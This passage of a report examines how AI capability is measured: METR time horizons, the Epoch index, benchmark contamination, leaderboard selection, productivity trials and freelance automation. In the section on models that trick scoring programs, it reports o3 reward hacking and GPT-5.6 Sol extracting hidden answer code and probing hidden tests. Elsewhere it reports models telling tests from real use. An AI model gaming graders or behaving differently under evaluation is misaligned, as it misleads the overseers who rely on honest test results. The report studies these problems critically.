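True item response theory uses the answer to every question, but Epoch often has only a benchmark's average score, so its method treats the whole benchmark as one item. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its influence on the index, even though the questions would be the same.

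### Hours or index points?

METR's time horizon is easier to understand than the Epoch index. A manager can understand "tasks that take a person three hours", but would need a list of other models' scores to interpret an index score of 2.65. However, METR's tasks are nearly all about computing, and testing each new model takes a week or more. The Epoch index covers mathematics, science, images and common sense as well as code, and calculating it takes seconds once the benchmark scores exist.

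Several models have both a horizon and a capability score. The horizons below come from January 2026 and the capability scores from the 2025 paper. The two groups did not always use the same settings.

| Model | Capability score | 50% time horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 60 minutes (32 to 106) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 101 minutes (58 to 170) |
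| o3 | 2.51 | 121 minutes (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 214 minutes (117 to 480) |

The two scales agree well. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and they give a formula for converting one into the other:

horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69C − 4.58).

For GPT-5, this formula gives a horizon of about three hours, which is within METR's interval. The best models gained about 0.55 capability points a year, which by the same formula multiplies the horizon by 7.6, or doubles it about every four months. That doubling time is close to METR's own figure.

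When the scales disagree, a single number usually leaves out differences between a model's skills. The formula puts o3's horizon at about 2.5 times that of Claude Opus 4, but METR measured it at 1.2 times. The intervals are wide, so the gap could be chance. However, Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A model that is unusually good at code will look better on METR's chart than on Epoch's.

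The index also lets researchers look for changes in the rate of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the rate almost doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 points a year to 0.69. But in simulations with no acceleration, their method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, so they recommend using it only to flag cases for further investigation.

In November 2026 METR reported on progress inside Anthropic, which had given it access to internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast on the index since October 2025 as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR had much more evidence than a list of scores, but outsiders can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic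 redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### Does human time measure difficulty for AI?

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's data by replacing the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve that could rise quickly in some places and slowly in others.

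The assumption held over most of the range, but tasks of 30 minutes were barely harder than tasks of 2 minutes. So going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The flexible curve also predicted results better on tasks left out of the fit. For some AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, its estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

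This hardly affects the overall trend. Frontier models left the flat region well before 2026, and Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth. They also estimated each AI's general ability on the tasks without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates shared 99.6% of their variation with METR's published horizons. METR's chart thus seems to be a good record of how able each AI was at this kind of work, even where the number of minutes is wrong.

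The finding is more worrying for longer tasks, because difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond 30 hours. If the difficulty curve has a second flat region between a week and a month, a small improvement could move horizons across that whole range. If the curve is steep there, progress could seem to stall. Human time may also be a poor predictor of AI success outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work in which it predicted success only weakly, both on questions about videos and on a broad range of economically useful tasks.

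### How fragile are the estimates?

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had penalized steep curves. Removing the penalty cut the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then tested other choices in the analysis and published the results. Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was the most sensitive to these choices, because the model was closest to the upper limit of what the task suite can measure.

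The researchers changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, when it had actually failed a few. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its success rate had gone up. The original failures had lengthened the horizon because the fitted curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. A few careless failures there flatten the curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

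Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced Opus 4.6's estimated horizon by 40%, to just over 7 hours. This could have indicated contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the main ones. Most of the drop came from removing a few problems about making machine-learning code run better, which the model was generally good at. There are so few long tasks that including or excluding a handful can change the estimate by hours.

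The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

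These errors are large enough to obscure whether a model's time horizon is 8 hours or 12. They matter much less for the trend, because METR's estimates doubled nearly eight times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Cutting the Opus 4.6 estimate by 40% would remove about three-quarters of one doubling, or roughly three months of progress at the recent rate.

ErnestScribbler (2026) reached a similar result in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by including the uncertainty in human times from the start. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but individual horizons were much less robust. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

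If every recorded time is twice what it should be, every horizon is also doubled, but the time between doublings stays the same. Only an error that changes with the length of the task can change the trend. ErnestScribbler describes one such error, which nobody outside METR can check. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to the others, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows.

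### No scale has equal steps

Critics argue that both measures have a deeper problem, which is that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like a thermometer's. On a thermometer, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change as going from 20 to 30. Without equal steps, it's unclear what a claim such as "AI progress is accelerating" means.

GPT-4 has a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, GPT-5 about 3.5 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours. The step from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 is more than twice as big as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 when measured in hours, but less than a third as big when measured in doublings. The data don't show which measure is closer to "capability". The choice between them also explains why METR's chart curves steeply upwards when drawn in hours, while Epoch's index rises in roughly a straight line. Under the conversion formula, each equal step on the index multiplies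 the horizon by the same factor.

Epoch's steps are no more natural than METR's, because they depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, with only its position and steepness varying. Another curve could fit the scores about as well and keep the models in nearly the same order, but space them differently.

The 2024 acceleration illustrates the problem. It appears on both the index and METR's chart, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Models that reason at length before answering appeared that year and were a real advance, but many new benchmarks for mathematics, code and multi-step reasoning appeared at around the same time. If these tests separate models more sharply than the old ones, the index could rise faster even if the models did not improve faster. METR's suite also combines different sets of tests, since its shortest tasks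 come from a different collection than most of the longer ones.

The charts show something about how fast AI is improving. They measure task length in hours of human work, which is a real unit, so it is meaningful to say that the length AI can handle on these tasks has doubled every few months. A doubling doesn't mean that AI is twice as capable, but task length matters to someone deciding what to delegate, whatever its relation to intelligence.

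Many practical questions can also be answered from the order of models' scores alone. If a company's best model today scores about as high as a rival's did in March, the company is behind by the number of months since March, even if the scale is stretched or squeezed. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues used the index in roughly this way. They found that the top ten models, including ones from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 points of one another, or less than five months of progress at the usual rate.

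## When does a high score mislead, and how can a claim be checked?

Capability charts are unreliable if the scores behind them are wrong. A score can be too high because the model learned the answers in training, because its developer published only the best of many entries, or because the model exploited a flaw in the scoring program. Other errors make AI look weaker than it is. Even an accurate score misleads if someone uses it to support a claim about something the test didn't measure.

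### Leaked answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 problems from the public history of software projects, so the problems and their fixes are on the open internet, where AI companies collect training data. OpenAI, which created this version of the benchmark in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

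One reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on every problem in the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one problem and its fix, down to the line numbers, when given only the task's ID.

This shows that the models had seen some answers, but not how much this raised their scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is a better clue to the size of the gain. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the problem never mentioned, and the model's written reasoning included that setting from memory of the software's history. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on this benchmark, although some of the solutions may have been good guesses.

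The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). One test requires a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that OpenAI had picked because they gave trouble. The 82 problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, which is still well above the 5–10% error rate estimated in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. If nobody can pass those 82 without inside knowledge, a system that lacks it can score at most about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so a system that programs better had little room to score higher.

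OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Most of the faults make a task unfairly hard, but some tests are so lax that an incomplete repair passes. By OpenAI's counts, a system without prior access to the answers should reach roughly 76% if the unfair tasks are impossible, but the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Either some models had been exposed to the answers, or many of the "broken" tasks can be passed with a lucky guess. Either way, the last few points are weak evidence of programming skill.

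OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it isn't a neutral judge of them, but it published enough examples for others to check. It now wants experienced developers to write new problems in private. The audits suggest this is expensive, since five engineers reviewed each of the 286 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. Epoch AI takes two much cheaper precautions. It cuts off internet access during the test and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix. These stop a model from looking up the answer, but it could still reproduce one from its training data.

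### The best of many entries

Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the votes between them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Companies could publish the best result and withhold the others. The highest of many ratings is usually inflated by luck. If a company enters 27 identical copies of a model, and each copy's rating has an independent standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average.

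Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for the AI company Cohere, tried this on a small scale. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097.

LMArena, which runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the ratings of the identical copies were within each other's margin of error. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can choose between two such ratings will choose the higher one. LMArena has a stronger case about the size of the effect. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, and the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ. LMArena estimates a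 gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes arrive.

Singh and colleagues want every private score published and a strict limit on private entries, such as three at a time. LMArena chose a milder remedy. If a company has tested more than ten versions at once, the winner's score stays "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes. This takes little effort and should remove most of the luck, but a company can still use the site's data to learn what voters there like. When Singh and colleagues trained a model partly on Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that an AI judge, not human voters, scored that test.

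Outsiders rarely know how many versions a company tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore calculate how many hidden entries a published lead could survive. If 27 independent versions are each exactly as good as a rival, there is a 75% chance that at least one will beat it by a margin that looks statistically significant at the 5% level:

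1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 75%.

Versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so 27 versions give fewer than 27 independent chances at a high score. In Yang and Chen's examples, the 27 were equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent versions.

Yang and Chen checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked freely available models. In 391 of them, the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically significant, even if developers had disclosed every version they tried. One of the three remaining leads would no longer be significant if the developer had privately tried as few as three versions. Readers should treat neighbours on a leaderboard as tied unless the publisher shows otherwise.

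### Models that trick the scoring program

An AI agent that can run commands can also interfere with the program that marks its work. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a machine-learning task on which OpenAI's o3 eventually did this in every run. Such behaviour was more than 43 times as common in one set of tasks as in another. METR suggests this may be because the model could read the whole scoring program in the first set, although those tasks may also have been harder.

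By June 2026 the problem was serious enough to spoil a measurement. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it built tricks into its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests were. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs:

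| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

None of these is clearly right. Counting a cheating run as a failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Leaving the runs out favours a model that cheats mainly when it is stuck, and left METR with no data for several long tasks. The top of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. A few runs can matter this much because, as The Decoder notes, only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

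METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating, and then several people review the suspicious runs. This makes evaluations take longer, and it can catch only the cheating that a reviewer recognises. It's better to keep the scoring program out of the model's reach where possible, but the model has to work on a real computer system, and designers may not think of every way it could reach the program.

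### Scores that are too low

The scaffold can lower a model's score. OpenAI, for example, tripled GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, software environment and token limits for SWE-bench Verified (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Scores rose significantly, so Epoch retested the key models and now leaves the old results off its standard chart. A reader who compared an old score with a new one would have credited the model with gains that came from the upgraded test setup.

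Token limits matter because an agent rereads its growing history at every step, so token use grows faster than the length of the task. Epoch currently allows a model 2 million new tokens and 20 million reread tokens, and a model that exceeds these limits has to submit whatever it has done so far. Epoch reports that models reach the limits only when something has gone wrong, such as getting stuck in a loop. A tester who set limits a tenth as large might record many failures only because models were cut off before they finished.

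More mundane faults have the same effect. Anthropic found that strict memory limits can end a run after a momentary spike in memory use, even if the run would otherwise have succeeded. According to The Decoder, Epoch found that the largest swings in results came from which company hosted the model.

Testing a model too few times can hide an ability that it shows only occasionally. A model with a 5% chance of success on each independent try will usually fail a single test, but it has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. In practice the gain is often smaller, because repeated attempts at the same task tend to have similar results. The single-try success rate is usually the useful figure for judging an office assistant, but it understates what an attacker who can keep trying could do with the model.

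Results also go out of date. In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published time horizon, and warned readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. Academic papers can be much further behind, since a model tested at the start of a project may be a year old by publication. A claim that "AI cannot do this" should therefore name the model and the date of the test.

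Correcting all these errors takes more effort, through better scaffolds, larger budgets, repeated runs and retests. But the comparison becomes biased if a developer puts months into its own model and an afternoon into a rival's. A fair comparison needs equal effort on each model, and a claim that a model cannot do something needs a serious attempt to get the model to do it.

Effort of this kind cannot deal with a model that recognises a test and behaves differently in it. Such a model might follow rules that it would break elsewhere, or fail to show an ability it has. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more often tell tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. Records of how a model behaves in ordinary use are a useful check, but developers hold most of them.

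### Does the test measure what its name says?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. SWE-bench Verified is meant to measure software engineering. According to Epoch AI, an experienced engineer who knew the code could fix about 90% of its problems in under an hour, and only three would take more than four hours. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can make small repairs, but weaker evidence that it can design a new system.

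For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts looked for this sort of gap in 445 papers that had introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

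Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark built from a school mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model could do well on the exam and still fail at similar problems with larger numbers.

The review stops at 2024, and its experts agreed only moderately when two of them read the same paper. It also judges what papers reported. A benchmark with a vague definition may still be a good predictor of something useful, but that has to be tested with data.

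*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are different abilities, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. But rankings often agreed about as well across these capability labels as within them. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models quite differently.

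The clearest failure was the accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias. Its ranking of models was closer to the rankings from the reasoning tests than to those from the other bias tests, so a model may score well mainly because it is good at answering questions. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report with a new model.

The result for capability labels calls for caution because the freely available models in the study range from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. In such a mix, the large models tend to score highest on everything, which makes all the rankings look alike. Rankings for different capabilities might differ more among frontier models alone. Until someone shows that they do, calling a model the best at reasoning may mean little more than that it is the best overall.

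### Three questions for any claim

*Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University policy brief by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), offers a simple way to handle these problems. The method is to ask what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. The brief applies these questions to GPQA, whose full version has 448 graduate-level science questions.

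According to the brief, a high score is good evidence that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A claim about specialised science in general needs further evidence, such as results on questions from medicine and engineering, and on questions the model answers in its own words. The claim that the model has graduate-level reasoning is largely unsupported. Supporting it would require results on different types of reasoning, including some outside science, and a comparison with performance on real graduate exams.

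All three claims can rest on the same score, even if none of the errors described above occurred. Salaudeen and colleagues admit that their ratings are subjective, and a critic could reasonably draw the line between the second and third claims elsewhere. But they rightly require whoever makes the broader claim to supply the extra evidence.

### The measurement trap

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco think that better tests will not be enough. They start from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Companies compete on public benchmarks and develop their models around them. As companies learn what a test rewards, its scores rise whether or not the models become more useful, so the scores stop being informative, and the same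 happens when a harder test replaces it.

Volkswagen engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and reduced the cars' emissions only while a test was running. An AI model could similarly learn to detect a test and behave differently during it, without anyone telling it to.

SWE-bench Verified and its replacement fit the essay's argument well. But a finished model does not normally change during an evaluation, so the essay's claim that models learn from a test while taking it is an overstatement. High scores mislead when developers train on the test or keep choosing the versions that do best on it, and testers can make both much harder.

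The obvious defence against misleading scores is to keep test items hidden. The best hidden items have answers that no model could have seen in training, as in CASP and forecasting contests. Refreshing a test with new items also helps. The vision models of the 2010s kept their ranking on new images, so the progress made over years of competition on one public test was real. Independent testers can look for cheating and report results that a developer would prefer to leave out.

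Each defence has a drawback. New items make it harder to extend an earlier trend in scores. Outsiders can't inspect a hidden test for faults, and SWE-Bench Pro shows how many faults can remain even in a public one. A hidden test also becomes less reliable if developers get a score after every attempt, because they can keep whatever changes raise it. Independent testers need access that the developer controls.

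Gasser and colleagues accept that new and hidden tests are necessary. They also propose regular reviews of whether a test still measures what it was designed to measure, several evaluators with different incentives, and "sunset clauses" that retire a benchmark unless someone revalidates it. The sunset clause is the most practical of these. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified 18 months after creating it, and a scheduled review might have found the faulty tests sooner. The trap is a good reason to distrust old public benchmarks on which companies compete, but a weak reason to distrust a new test with unseen questions.

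### A checklist at work

The cases so far suggest seven things to look for in an announcement:

1. The exact claim, and whether the tasks represent it.
2. The model version, the date and the test setup.
3. Whether the model could have seen the answers, and whether anyone has checked the tests for faults.
4. How many versions and attempts there were, and how the publisher chose which to report.
5. Whether people reviewed the runs for cheating.
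6. The margin of error.
7. Who ran the test, and who could block the result.

METR's 26 June 2026 announcement of its GPT-5.6 Sol results is a good example to check against the list, because it is unusually open about its weaknesses. It covers most of the list, naming the model, describing the cheating and giving wide error margins. On the last item, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but also that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

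| Claim | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The model cheated more than any other public model METR had tested on this type of scaffold | Survives | It is a direct comparison, though it covers only detected cheating, and the wording of instructions can affect the rate |
| Its time horizon is about 11 hours | Needs more evidence | The figure depends on the rule for cheating runs, and METR does not consider it robust |
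| Its time horizon is over 270 hours | Fails | It counts cheating as success and is far beyond the longest task in the suite |
| Its software and research skills are not far beyond those of other leading models | Plausible, needs more evidence | It rests on the long-term trend and on scores that OpenAI shared with METR |
| It could not fully automate AI research | Plausible, needs more evidence | It depends on the claim above, not on a direct test |
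| OpenAI would probably also catch more dangerous behaviour | Needs much more evidence | Catching obvious misbehaviour says little about a model that hides it well |

METR itself raises the objection in the last row. It would be more worried if future models seemed to misbehave much less, since they might only have learned to avoid detection. It says a test before release cannot settle this question without deep access to the company's systems.

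An announcement that gave only the 11.3 hours would have looked more authoritative, and most of these verdicts would have been impossible to reach.

### A boast and a forecast that failed

In April 2025 Meta advertised a Chatbot Arena rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it in second place. The rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, as Meta disclosed in small print. When LMArena tested the version people could download, it ranked 32nd. Both results may well have been accurate. Meta's claim failed the second item of the checklist, and a few days of voting on the downloadable version were enough to show it.

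Tests have also shown that some people expected too little of AI. Researchers used a set of tasks called Think Fast to measure how well language models do when they have to answer at once, without first writing out their reasoning as they usually do. Using data up to April 2026, they predicted that the time horizon under this restriction would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. That is more than a sceptic might expect of models that can't write out their reasoning.

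They then tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes from mathematics alone. The model solved so much of the suite that the researchers could only narrow its horizon to between 8 minutes and an hour, but even 8 minutes is more than they had predicted for 2028.

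## Do high scores mean useful work?

A model can earn a high score legitimately and still be much less useful at work than the score suggests. Benchmark designers have to give every model the same task and mark the results cheaply, so they favour self-contained tasks with clear instructions and answers a program can check. Few jobs consist of such tasks. An employee often has to work out what a client really wants, find out what the team decided last year and judge whether the result is good enough.

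*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which AI gave programmers a 56% speedup. The programmers had to write a very basic web server and could see the tests it had to pass. The AI had probably been trained on many similar programs. Becker and colleagues, who work at METR, ran their own trial to measure how AI affects ordinary work.

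### Do AI tools make developers faster?

Between February and June 2025, sixteen experienced developers worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours on average, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

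Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast a saving of nearly 40%.

Becker and colleagues found several likely causes. The developers knew their projects so well that AI could add little to what they knew, and it lacked their unwritten knowledge of the code. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. These causes would not apply in the same way to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where Becker and colleagues think AI could still save a lot of time.

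The developers misjudged their own speed, which is a good reason to be wary of surveys on AI and productivity. METR (2026) still uses surveys because they are cheap, but calls them a flawed complement to other evidence.

#### The second trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to help. METR (2026) estimated that it cut working time by 18% for the returning developers (interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero.

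METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true saving was probably larger. By then, many developers didn't want to do half of their work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse.

A trial can underestimate the time AI saves if developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has 30 tasks that would take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for 10 of them but makes no difference to the other 20. The true saving is about 17%. If the developer holds back five of those 10 tasks from the trial, the measured saving will be only 10%.

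The first trial may have had a milder version of this problem. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they had submitted well-defined tasks and held back large, open-ended ones, where AI might have helped more.

Timekeeping had also become harder, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran. The change from a 19% loss to an 18% saving is therefore poor evidence of how much the tools improved. Based partly on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before.

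METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) reports a pilot of a design that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. Each participant had eight hours to speed up the same AI training program, using a randomly assigned AI model. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. This is a large gain between two models released in the same year. But the task was of the kind that suits AI best, because a computer can measure running time exactly.

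### Would a maintainer accept the code?

METR also tested whether automatic marking helped explain why benchmark scores didn't match the results of the first developer trial. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects. One task was to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. The original developer had written 26 tests of whether such a function works, but tests of this kind don't measure whether the documentation is clear or the code is easy to maintain.

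The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 points. METR's staff read 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that none was ready to use. Even the four that had passed the tests would have taken an estimated 26 minutes on average to fix, about a third of the time the original developers had taken to do the tasks. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor or missing documentation.

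That study was small, and its reviewers did not work on the projects. For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes for tasks from SWE-bench Verified without knowing who or what had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them.

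After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests. The models' scores were 24 percentage points lower on average when maintainers marked the changes. Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, but others broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and try again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The study does show that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified did not mean a model could finish 60% of real tasks unaided.

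The coding company Cognition has since built this standard into a benchmark, *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026), which gives AI-written changes credit according to whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 49.1% for that model, 32.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and between 41% and 46% for three other leading models. The 17-point rise from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 shows that models can improve quickly on this standard too, though these results don't form a trend with METR's because the tasks differ.

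### Novices in a biology laboratory

By 2025, leading models outperformed experts on written tests of planning and troubleshooting biology experiments. This raised the worry that the models could help untrained people do dangerous work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little experience of lab work.

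The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, but with only nine successes, the trial could not have detected even a fairly large effect. The 95% interval for AI's effect ranges from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

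In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with AI succeeded, against 55.3% of the group without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably gave modest help, much less than its scores on written tests would suggest.

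Part of the problem was that models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not easily spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone. The models dated from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence of how much the models of late 2026 would help.

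### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI can complete a paid freelance project to a standard that a client would accept. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. They hired 358 freelancers from the website Upwork, most of whom sold them samples of past work, and kept 240 of an initial 550 projects. These include product designs, animated videos, floor plans, games and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the average was 28.9 hours and $633.

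The AI receives the client's written brief and all the files the freelancer had. For each project, three people compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. The organisers keep 230 projects private to limit contamination.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects, or about six. It would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. The judges found that 46% of the AI systems' submissions were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, and nearly 18% had corrupted files. One common failure was a video far shorter than the client had asked for, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

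The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but agreement would be high even by chance because almost every project failed. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI systems' work becomes more complex.

By mid-2026 the best rate had risen to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic then published scores for newer models in November.

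| Model | Automation rate | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | Anthropic |
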